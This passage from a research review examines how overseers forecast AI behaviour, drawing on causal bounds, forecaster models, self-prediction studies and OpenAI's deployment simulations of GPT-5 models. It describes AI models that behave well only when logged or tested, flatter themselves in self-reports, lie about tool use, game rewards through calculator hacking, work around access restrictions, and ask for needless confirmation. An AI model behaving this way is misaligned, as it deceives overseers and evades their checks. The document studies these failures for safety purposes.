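| What the overseer knows | Lowest gap, A over B | Lowest gap, B over A |
|---|---|---|
| The drug will raise everyone's blood pressure | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but the AI's model may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same, but the AI may have a slightly different goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
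| 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure will change | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the probabilities in the AI's model can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1. In the third, the AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the hospital's at least 90% of the time when the hospital counts a patient as recovered. The fourth row gives the gaps for patients with high blood pressure in an older population. Bellot and colleagues note that their formula for this case is not exact, so an AI may be predictable even when the formula does not show it.

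### An assistant that always asked permission

In a hypothetical case, an assistant has made 2,000 changes to a customer's files and asked permission every time. The assistant knew that a program was logging everything it did. The customer now wants to turn off the logging to save money. Two accounts of the assistant's disposition fit the record.

| | Logging on | Logging off |
|---|---|---|
| It asks because it wants the customer's consent | Asks | Asks |
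| It asks because the log would expose it if it didn't | Asks | Doesn't ask |

Both accounts predict all 2,000 requests, so the record doesn't change the odds between them. The same is true of clean results when an AI can recognise every test. The new condition never held, so in the formula u is 1 and the lowest preference gap is −1. The record also doesn't meet one of the formula's assumptions, because the assistant never tried changing a file without permission.

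Suppose instead that the logging program had crashed during 20 of the 2,000 changes, and that the assistant knew the program was down but still asked permission. This would refute the second account as it stands. But if the program crashed only at weekends, when the assistant had nothing important to do, the assistant might have asked because it had no reason to take a risk. The customer would learn more by turning the program off at random times.

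Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this point for finite sets of tests and AIs that can respond to signs of evaluation. He also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when its instructions openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when they signalled one indirectly. Because he trained the model to do this, the experiment shows that such models are possible, but not how common they are. He adds that tests remain useful for finding failures and for measuring how an AI behaves under the tested conditions.

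A record of past behaviour may reveal even less about an AI's intentions than about its future choices. In the medical example, A cures 60% of all patients and B cures 40%. An AI that chooses A might believe that this harms nobody, or that it harms as many as 40% of patients, who would have recovered with B but won't with A. Bellot and colleagues also consider a definition of fairness under which a decision is fair if the person affected would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as another race or sex. They prove that no record of behaviour can establish whether an AI believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

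### What would narrow the range

More data of the same kind won't help, so the overseer needs either new interventions or information about the AI's internal states. *SIFT* (2026) reaches this conclusion in a proof about methods for checking an AI's stated reasoning.

*Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for AI agents, points out that a step-by-step record may distinguish two agents that have the same success rate but make decisions differently.

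Observing the AI in more than one environment also helps. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI's model is accurate in several environments, the range is never wider than with one and can be narrower. Suppose the new hospital will put all its patients on a special diet as well as the drug. If 40% of patients in the record were already on the diet, whatever their blood pressure, then only 16% both had high blood pressure and were on the diet, and the other 84% are unseen cases. If the AI has also worked in a trial that put everyone on the diet, only high blood pressure has to occur by chance, and the unseen share falls to 60%.

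In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate small grids. When it needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key and reached its goal. A model that wants the key only for the door would do this, but so would one that is drawn to keys in general. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When a grid had two equally good routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key about two thirds of the time.

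Arghal and colleagues note that experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal completely. This would require an experimenter who can design environments freely and an agent that sees everything in them, pursues its goal perfectly and does equally well in new ones. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

An overseer who can give the AI new goals may be able to recover its model of the world. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also prove that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to agents that see only part of their environment or act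 partly at random, though with larger errors.

The method in the 2026 paper uses pairs of goals. An agent can aim for an event to happen more than k times in 20 tries, or for it to happen k times or fewer. If it believes the event has a 35% chance each time, it should prefer "more than k" when k is 6 or less, and switch when k reaches 7. The switching point reveals the probability it assigns to the event. *General agents contain world models* (2025), another version of the original paper, cautions that the proof shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An overseer who has only a record of the AI's past behaviour can't use this method, because it requires offering the AI a choice of goals.

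She can also narrow the range by learning what the AI believes about cause and effect. Suppose she knew the medical AI believes patients respond to treatment the same way whether their blood pressure is naturally high or high because of the drug. She could then tell from the record that the AI would expect 100% of patients to recover with A and 50% with B, so it would choose A.

Knowing the AI's goals matters at least as much. If we know a dog wants food, we can often infer where it believes the food is from where it looks. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two explain the same behaviour.

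*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why training may not give an AI the goal its developer intended. In one example, a developer trains an AI to say whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer that are always right. The AI might learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would think. The two goals lead to the same answers throughout training, but to different answers about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

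They prove that if training doesn't favour one of these goals over the other, it may produce either. They also point out that the 2025 bounds apply to an AI whose goal differs from the recorded one only if the two goals are correlated. The range in the third row of the table above therefore doesn't cover an AI whose goal matched the hospital's during training but is unrelated to it afterwards.

### Worst cases and average predictions

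The bounds cover every model that fits the record, however far-fetched, so a forecaster may do well on average even when the bounds are wide. In both models of the medical AI, patients belong to five equally common groups. Three of these groups have normal blood pressure, and the record doesn't show how they would respond to either treatment if a drug raised their blood pressure. That leaves six unknown outcomes, each either recovery or no recovery, so there are 64 possible models of this kind. The AI would choose A in 42 of them, choose B in 7, and be indifferent in 15. If all 64 were equally likely, a forecast of A would usually be right, although the overseer can't rule out B.

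The record can't show whether they are equally likely. Bellot and colleagues contrast their approach with work by Yoshua Bengio and others, who give each possible model a probability based on the data and use those probabilities to calculate the risk of harm. Such a calculation can produce useful forecasts even from a record that rules out nothing, but the forecasts depend partly on the forecaster's starting probabilities. In the permission example, they depend entirely on those starting probabilities. A forecaster who has seen records of what many other assistants did when their logging stopped would have better starting probabilities, and an AI trained on such records might learn them without anyone writing them down.

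The bounds may also be too narrow, because an AI may not maximise expected utility. A developer might train it never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility. This would violate the assumption but make the AI easier to predict. It would be more worrying if the AI didn't act on what it believes.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for this in gpt-oss-20b, again in a grid with a key and a door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from its choices. They then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best action according to those beliefs. On a scale set by the inferred values, the average loss was 0.47 when the model had to act immediately and 0.27 when it could reason first. In three cases they describe, the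 model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it.

Some of this loss may come from errors in the estimates. The inferred values predicted only 45% of the choices the model made in new positions after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible moves. The study also covers only one small model in one artificial task. Bellot and colleagues have a version of their theorem for an imperfect AI, in which the overseer rules out a choice only if another beats it by some minimum amount. This allows for an AI that can't distinguish two nearly equal options, but the overseer would have to set the minimum very high to allow for an AI that walks into walls it knows are there.

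## Forecasts made by AI models, about others and about themselves

An AI model can learn from far more records of behaviour than a person can, so an overseer might train one to forecast what another AI will do.

### Training one model to forecast another

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained what they call Behavior Forecasters. Each one predicts the behavior of one target model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The forecaster reads a single run of the target, including the question, reasoning and answer, and estimates how the target would behave in other runs.

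It can estimate rerun consistency, which is the probability that the target would give the same answer if it faced the same question again, and counterfactual sensitivity, which is how much less often the target would give that answer if the question lacked a particular part. A customer whose assistant has just asked permission to change a file might want both figures, to judge whether it would ask next time and whether it would still have asked if its instructions hadn't mentioned that a program was logging its actions.

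Levy and colleagues used simpler material, namely maths word problems, logic puzzles and factual claims checked against Wikipedia. To establish the correct forecasts, they ran the target ten times on each question, and ten more times with each part removed. The forecaster began as a copy of the target and learned to match these results. They compared it with two much larger models, which read the same runs but had no training on the target. The table gives rank correlations for the target Qwen3.5-2B, where 1 means the predictor ordered all the cases correctly and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

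| | Counterfactual sensitivity | Rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that Levy and colleagues estimate for the larger models. The researchers think the larger models did worse because they took the target's written reasoning at face value. Reasoning models often don't mention things that influenced their answer, such as a hint in the question. The trained forecaster can learn what tends to follow a certain kind of reasoning, even if that reasoning doesn't accurately describe how the target reached its answer.

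Their experiments support this explanation better for one task than for the other. When OLMo-3-7B-Think was the target, hiding its reasoning from the forecaster reduced the forecaster's score for rerun consistency from 0.57 to 0.32. The forecaster's score for counterfactual sensitivity fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, so it must have relied almost entirely on the question and the answer for that task.

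An overseer will often need forecasts for a kind of task that the forecaster hasn't seen. To test how forecasters handle this, Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for OLMo on two of the three datasets and tested them on the third, before and after brief extra training on it.

| New dataset | Sensitivity, before and after | Consistency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | 0.37, 0.64 | 0.24, 0.54 |
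| Logic puzzles | 0.45, 0.66 | 0.005, 0.44 |
| Maths problems | 0.65, 0.85 | 0.12, 0.19 |

Before the extra training, the forecaster could barely predict how consistently OLMo would answer logic puzzles. Forecasting worked better when the test questions were closer to the training questions. Without extra training, a forecaster trained on other Wikipedia claims still beat both larger models on claims involving numbers.

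Levy and colleagues also adapted the sensitivity forecaster to predict whether OLMo would have answered differently without a hint. The adapted forecaster scored 0.80, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 without any training on OLMo. A forecaster trained only for this task scored 0.73, so training on a target doesn't always give a small model an advantage over a larger one without that training. Levy and colleagues say they haven't established how well their method extends to very different tasks. None of their tasks gave the target an incentive to hide anything.

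### What models predict about themselves

When Levy and colleagues had OLMo read its own runs, its forecasts were much worse than those of the trained forecaster and the two larger models, even though we might expect a model to understand its own reasoning better than an outsider would.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied self-prediction on a larger scale. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine existing evaluations of behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. Each evaluation covers many situations and measures a model's rate of the behaviour in each one. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each situation is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it.

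Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its own rates, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives way more often, even if its predictions are too high or too low overall. They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and had an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, make forecasts from the target's record.

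| What the predictor sees | Model predicts itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's results in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, forecast by the outside model |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, asked about AI agents in general |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. When the models had seen the exact questions, the average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with the target's behaviour, higher than the target's own prediction. The average of the other models' measured behaviour, which required no predictions from any model, had a correlation of 0.53.

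Blandfort and Pawar also tried watching the model instead of asking it. They had another model write new scenarios from the description of each situation, then measured how the target model behaved in them. Its behaviour in these proxy scenarios had a correlation of only 0.14 with its behaviour in the real evaluation. The correlation was much higher, at 0.56, in an evaluation of misaligned actions by agents. An overseer who wants to simulate a model therefore can't assume that invented scenarios will predict its real behaviour, which is one reason to replay real conversations, as OpenAI does.

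### Why the answers are generic

A model's description of itself is generic if it fits other models about as well as the one that gave it. A student who says he is most likely to fall asleep in lectures after lunch is probably right, but we could have guessed the same about any student. The models' predictions about themselves were also generic. When they had seen the exact questions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

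*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 estimated how likely it was to use any of a list of built-in functions when writing a certain short program. It said 92%, explaining that programmers normally use the function "max" for this. It then wrote the program five times and used a function from the list in only one of them. Its explanation was a reasonable account of how people write such programs, but not of how the model wrote this one.

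Generic answers would be all that anyone could give if every model behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model. Let r be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and let c be the highest correlation that any predictor could achieve, since the measured rates contain some noise. The share specific to the model is then

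$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

If r were 0.6 and c were 0.8, the share would be about 44%. They found that it was only about 4% for ability in different exam subjects, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard, but as high as 97% in tests of whether agents keep to a policy. The models had plenty to know about themselves in those policy tests, yet their self-reports were almost useless. However, the tests involve long interactions, and the models saw only the beginning, so they may have failed because the rest was hard to foresee.

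Models consistently gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Where a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates for themselves that averaged 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any subject. Models' answers were more informative when they had to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, perhaps because they didn't have to state an unflattering rate. The correlation was 0.22 for these choices, compared with 0.04 for a direct question.

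An overseer should therefore be little reassured when a model says it would never do something. It would be better to ask the model what AI agents in general would do, or to measure a similar model. Blandfort and Pawar can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, and they can't detect whether a model behaved well because it recognised the evaluation. They found no significant improvement in self-reports among the larger models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but their data can't rule out a small improvement.

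### Do models have privileged knowledge of themselves?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Looking Inward*. They argued that a model can learn about itself by introspection, which they define as access to facts about itself that cannot be derived from its training data. They asked models about single responses, such as whether the next number a model gave in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

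Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same examples. If the second model has the same evidence but makes worse predictions, the first may have some other source of information. Llama 3.1 70B's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions also moved towards the new behaviour. The models couldn't predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories.

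This evidence for introspection now looks weaker. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that GPT-4o might be worse at learning Llama's habits because the two models differ in their training data or in how they learn, even if Llama has no special access to its own habits. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study in which models predicted each other better the more similar they were. Every model is most similar to itself, and the study found no advantage in self-prediction beyond the effect of this similarity.

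Newer versions of the test have given mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. Zeng and colleagues used training to improve self-prediction in three families of models, but concluded that the improvement didn't consistently come from introspection. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that outsiders predict a model's behaviour better when given its own explanation of an answer than when given an explanation from an unrelated model that gave the same answer.

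The strongest recent evidence for privileged knowledge comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The researchers added a role called the observer to the model Qwen3.6-27B, alongside its usual role as an assistant. The observer answers questions about the assistant, and training rewards it only for accuracy. Because both roles use the same network, the observer has access to whatever the assistant computes from the conversation.

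In one test, each predictor saw only a user's message and answered multiple-choice questions about how the assistant would respond. If the user asked for a joke, for example, a question might be whether the assistant would greet the user first or go straight to the joke. There were 489 questions.

| Predictor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 71% |
| Observer | 63% |
| The assistant, asked directly | 58% |
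| The same model, judging the conversation as an outsider | 50% |
| GLM-5.3, an outside model | 48% |
| Observer trained from another model | 43% |

The observer did 20 percentage points better than one that the researchers built from another model and trained on the same examples. Privileged knowledge may not explain all of this gap. The second observer also did worse than GLM-5.3, which had no training on these examples, so the second observer's training may have worked badly. The activation oracle, which did best, is a separate model that reads the target's internal activity. Its developers had trained it to predict behaviour and also wrote the dataset for this test, so it may have benefited from familiar questions.

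These results are easier to reconcile with the poor self-reports in *Strangers to Themselves* if we distinguish predicting a single response from predicting a rate. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model reading a prompt already computes something about the response it will give, and that training can teach it to report this. But it doesn't compute how often it gives way across hundreds of different conversations while reading any one of them. They trained four models on records of the models' own rates. The models learned to predict those rates, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. If this explanation is right, models' privileged knowledge of themselves is of limited use to an overseer, who wants to know how a model will behave in situations it hasn't yet met.

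### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The best predictors in these experiments were also the least independent of the models they judged. The Behavior Forecaster starts as a copy of its target, and the observer shares a network with the assistant. The researchers who built the observer consider it plausible that it would be misaligned if the assistant were. They advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

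A predictor with goals of its own could give accurate forecasts for years and then mislead the overseer when a forecast mattered enough. A good record wouldn't rule this out, just as good test results don't rule out misbehaviour by an AI that can recognise tests. Researchers at the AI safety organisation LawZero and several universities propose to avoid the problem by training a predictor that has no such goals (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). They call it disinterested because it has no stake in the effects of its predictions.

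Bengio and colleagues' predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data and some starting probabilities. The data distinguish facts from claims. If a company writes that its model is safe, the data record as a fact only that the company wrote this, and the predictor has to estimate separately how likely it is that the model is safe. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will teach the predictor to explain what people say instead of imitating it. A predictor that imitated people might also pick up their goals, including self-preservation.

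The predictor's training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that it must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its forecasts led to once somebody used them. This excludes on-policy feedback, in which the use of a model's outputs generates the signals that train it. Developers couldn't even choose between two versions of the predictor by comparing how accurate they had been in use. They could include the outcomes in a later predictor's training data, but only as ordinary observations. A disinterested predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts, but it doesn't learn to prefer some of those effects to others.

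### Forecasts that make themselves true

Rewarding a predictor for being right can do harm, because a forecast can change the behavior it predicts. Suppose a customer asks how often a coding assistant will work around its access restrictions. If the forecast is above 50%, the customer will impose restrictions so strict that the assistant can hardly do its job, and it will work around them in 95% of tasks. If the forecast is lower, the customer will impose looser restrictions, and the assistant will work around them in 20% of tasks. Forecasts of 95% and 20% would therefore both be correct.

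Now suppose the developers train the predictor on how accurate its forecasts turn out to be. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where what happened counts as 1 if the assistant worked around the restrictions and 0 if it didn't. The average error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), so the two forecasts have average errors of

$$0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475 \qquad 0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.16$$

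Training would favour the forecast of 95%, because it makes the assistant's behaviour easier to predict. The customer would end up with almost five times as many violations, even though the predictor's forecasts would be very accurate. This could happen without the predictor intending it, since training would select whatever forecasts had the smallest errors.

Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for choosing 95%, but something still has to decide which forecast to give the customer. Bengio and colleagues leave this to an ordinary program outside the predictor. The predictor estimates what would happen after each possible forecast, and the program chooses among the forecasts that would come true, using explicit criteria that people can inspect. If the criterion were safety, it would choose 20%. The customer could also avoid the problem by asking what the assistant would do under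 strict restrictions and under loose ones, then choosing the restrictions herself.

Sometimes no forecast would come true. Suppose the assistant works around its restrictions in 80% of tasks when unsupervised and in 5% when supervised, and the customer supervises it only if the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% would lead to a rate of 5%, and any other forecast would lead to a rate of 80%. The program would then look for the forecast with the smallest error, which is 50%, and the customer would leave the assistant unsupervised. The most accurate forecast would therefore lead to the worse outcome, so the program would need to account for safety as well as accuracy.

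### What the safety argument assumes

Training might produce a predictor that steers the world even if steering isn't rewarded, but Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely. They add a guardrail that withholds a forecast if the predictor itself estimates that releasing it would be too likely to cause harm. To get harmful forecasts past the guardrail, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate the harm. For the kinds of harm they consider, it would have to do this in a coordinated way over many questions, or else make very large errors. They argue that few possible predictors would make such errors by chance, and that nothing in the training favours those few.

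They put this into a theorem. Group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training data, and let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

As an illustration, if R were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think both quantities are small, but the theorem doesn't show that they are. Predictors that fit the data equally well could have more in common than the argument allows. If a dangerous pattern of errors happened to occur together with some feature that training favours for other reasons, C could be large.

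The argument also leaves out honest mistakes, which matter a great deal to an overseer deciding whether to release an AI. She might rely on a single forecast, and a predictor with no goals could get that forecast wrong because it had too little data. If an assistant's past behaviour fits two dispositions equally well, even an honest predictor can at best report that it is uncertain which one the assistant has.

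Several other conditions could fail. The people who assemble the data must not slant them towards a harmful outcome, and the method for separating facts from claims exists so far only as a list of requirements. The predictor might have beliefs that it can't express in words, so its stated reasons might not reveal everything that affects its forecasts. The argument covers only a single predictor, not several that interact or agents built on top of one. A commercial developer might find consequence-invariance hard to maintain. If it kept the predictors that customers liked and retired those whose forecasts had caused trouble, it would be selecting predictors by their consequences, even if its training code didn't.

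### What the rejected AIs would have done

Even an honest predictor needs data on how its forecasts turned out. An overseer who acts on the forecasts can collect this data only for the AIs she releases, because she never learns whether the ones she rejected would have misbehaved.

Suppose she has judged 1,000 AIs, released 820 and rejected 180. Of those she released, 10 turned out to be misaligned. This record fits the earlier example, in which a tenth of all AIs were misaligned and the predictor judged 90% of them correctly, but it also fits a predictor that does no better than chance.

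| | Released, misaligned | Released, aligned | Rejected, misaligned | Rejected, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor with 90% accuracy | 10 | 810 | 90 | 90 |
| Lottery | 10 | 810 | 2 | 178 |

In the second row, only 12 of the 1,000 AIs were misaligned to begin with, and the predictor rejected AIs roughly at random. The overseer sees only the first two columns, which are the same in both rows. She could conclude that the predictor works well, because it was right about 98.8% of the AIs she released, even though it stopped only two bad AIs and kept 178 good ones from being used. Judging more AIs in the same way wouldn't help her distinguish the two cases, and neither would training a new predictor on the results.

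She could find out by releasing a few of the rejected AIs at random. If she released 20, she would expect about 10 to be misaligned in the first case and probably none in the second. This would be reasonable for AIs that can do little damage, or that she can restrict and watch closely. But the restrictions might change how the AIs behave, and the experiment is too dangerous if a single misaligned AI could cause a disaster.

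Levy and colleagues didn't have this difficulty, because they could rerun their target with any part of the question removed, and nothing depended on its answers. An overseer can do the same with a rejected AI in tests, but she learns only how it behaves in tests.

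## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in GPT-5 models

An overseer who releases an AI can at least check whether her forecast of its behaviour was right. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI make forecasts by replaying users' conversations, a method they call deployment simulation, and check them after release.

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply in a random sample of users' recent conversations with GPT-5.2. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. For each kind on the list, they write instructions for a grader, another AI model. They then freeze the instructions and use the share of replies the grader flags as the forecast. After the release, the same grader reads a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies to users, and the researchers compare the share it flags with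 the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of its 20 categories of misbehaviour, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. The study left out business customers, users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of what the models do.

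The method simulates one reply at a time, so it misses anything that develops over a longer exchange. However, simulating several turns made no meaningful difference in preliminary experiments. A more serious limitation is that the forecast and the outcome depend on the same grader. If the grader overlooks a subtle kind of deception, it will do so both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate.

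### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may only want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 categories, and in those nine, the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next 13 times. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

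There are only thirteen cases, and just four involve GPT-5.4, the one model whose outcomes the researchers hadn't seen when they fixed their forecasts. Three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts concern extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the Challenging Prompts test for extremism, so the method predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. When they included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

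Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
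|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lies about tools more than tripled. The simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly, whereas a forecast based on the old rate would have been far too low. But the simulation wrongly predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve.

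Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates, over 60 forecasts for three models. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing would change.

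The researchers had registered in advance a stricter comparison with that assumption. If the grader flags K of N real replies, a forecast rate of p gets the penalty

$$-\frac{K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

which is lowest when p equals the actual rate. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about 66% of the time, so the study gives no evidence that it is better overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and the 54% but not this result.

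The average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead of the old rates, while excluding lies about tools would have put it much further behind. The simulation did better than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most for a release decision. That seems right, but nobody knows before the release which rates will change a lot. An overseer who sees a forecast of a large change would want to know how often such forecasts come true, which the 92% figure doesn't measure.

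### Forecasts revised after the release

The team made the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table after the model's release. It had registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, but afterwards it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts were blind to the results, but OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide whether to release GPT-5.4.

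The table below shows each version's results as p-values. Each p-value is the probability that the simulation would do at least this well if it were no better than the alternative.

| | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team corrected two mistakes that it found after seeing the outcomes. One made the estimates from Challenging Prompts too weak, and the other put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better. Williams and colleagues disclose this and do not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. The forecasts that existed when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 did not clearly beat either alternative.

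### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

What OpenAI calls calculator hacking began with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far people can rely on the method.

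A forecast can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions under which the model really runs. To separate these, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own users' conversations. Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, S the rate when they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, and A the actual rate. Then

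$$\frac{F}{A}=\frac{F}{S}\times\frac{S}{A}$$

F/S is the error from the change in conversations, since everything else stays the same. S/A is the error from the simulated environment, since the conversations now come from the right model. The two errors can cancel, so if the change in conversations doubled the forecast and the environment halved it, the forecast would be right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened because they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve users, and say they have since fixed this.

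An overseer can check for this kind of error before a release by simulating the model already in use. A simulation of GPT-5.2 on its own conversations estimated harassment at 37.6 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 56.0. The forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was therefore probably too low, though comparing it with 37.6 could still indicate how much the rate would change. The comparison suggested almost no change, but harassment rose by 13%.

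The actual rates also change during a single model's deployment. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week than it did from one model to the next, though in the categories with the largest changes the new model made more difference. OpenAI had adjusted the models' standing instructions in the meantime, which may explain some of the variation. The forecast therefore partly measures how people are using the model that month, and the researchers think their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had used only the most recent conversations.

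When the researchers audited a simulation of GPT-5.1, they detected calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. They had also predicted that GPT-5.4 would bring no new kind of misaligned behaviour more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 replies, and they found none. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations they examined. They assume that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times, but their only evidence is that it detected calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

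### Whether the model takes the simulation for a test

Williams and colleagues tested whether replayed conversations reduce evaluation awareness by comparing GPT-5.2's behaviour in real use, in simulation and in a range of traditional tests. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to label each conversation as a test or as real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that its alignment was being tested, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored.

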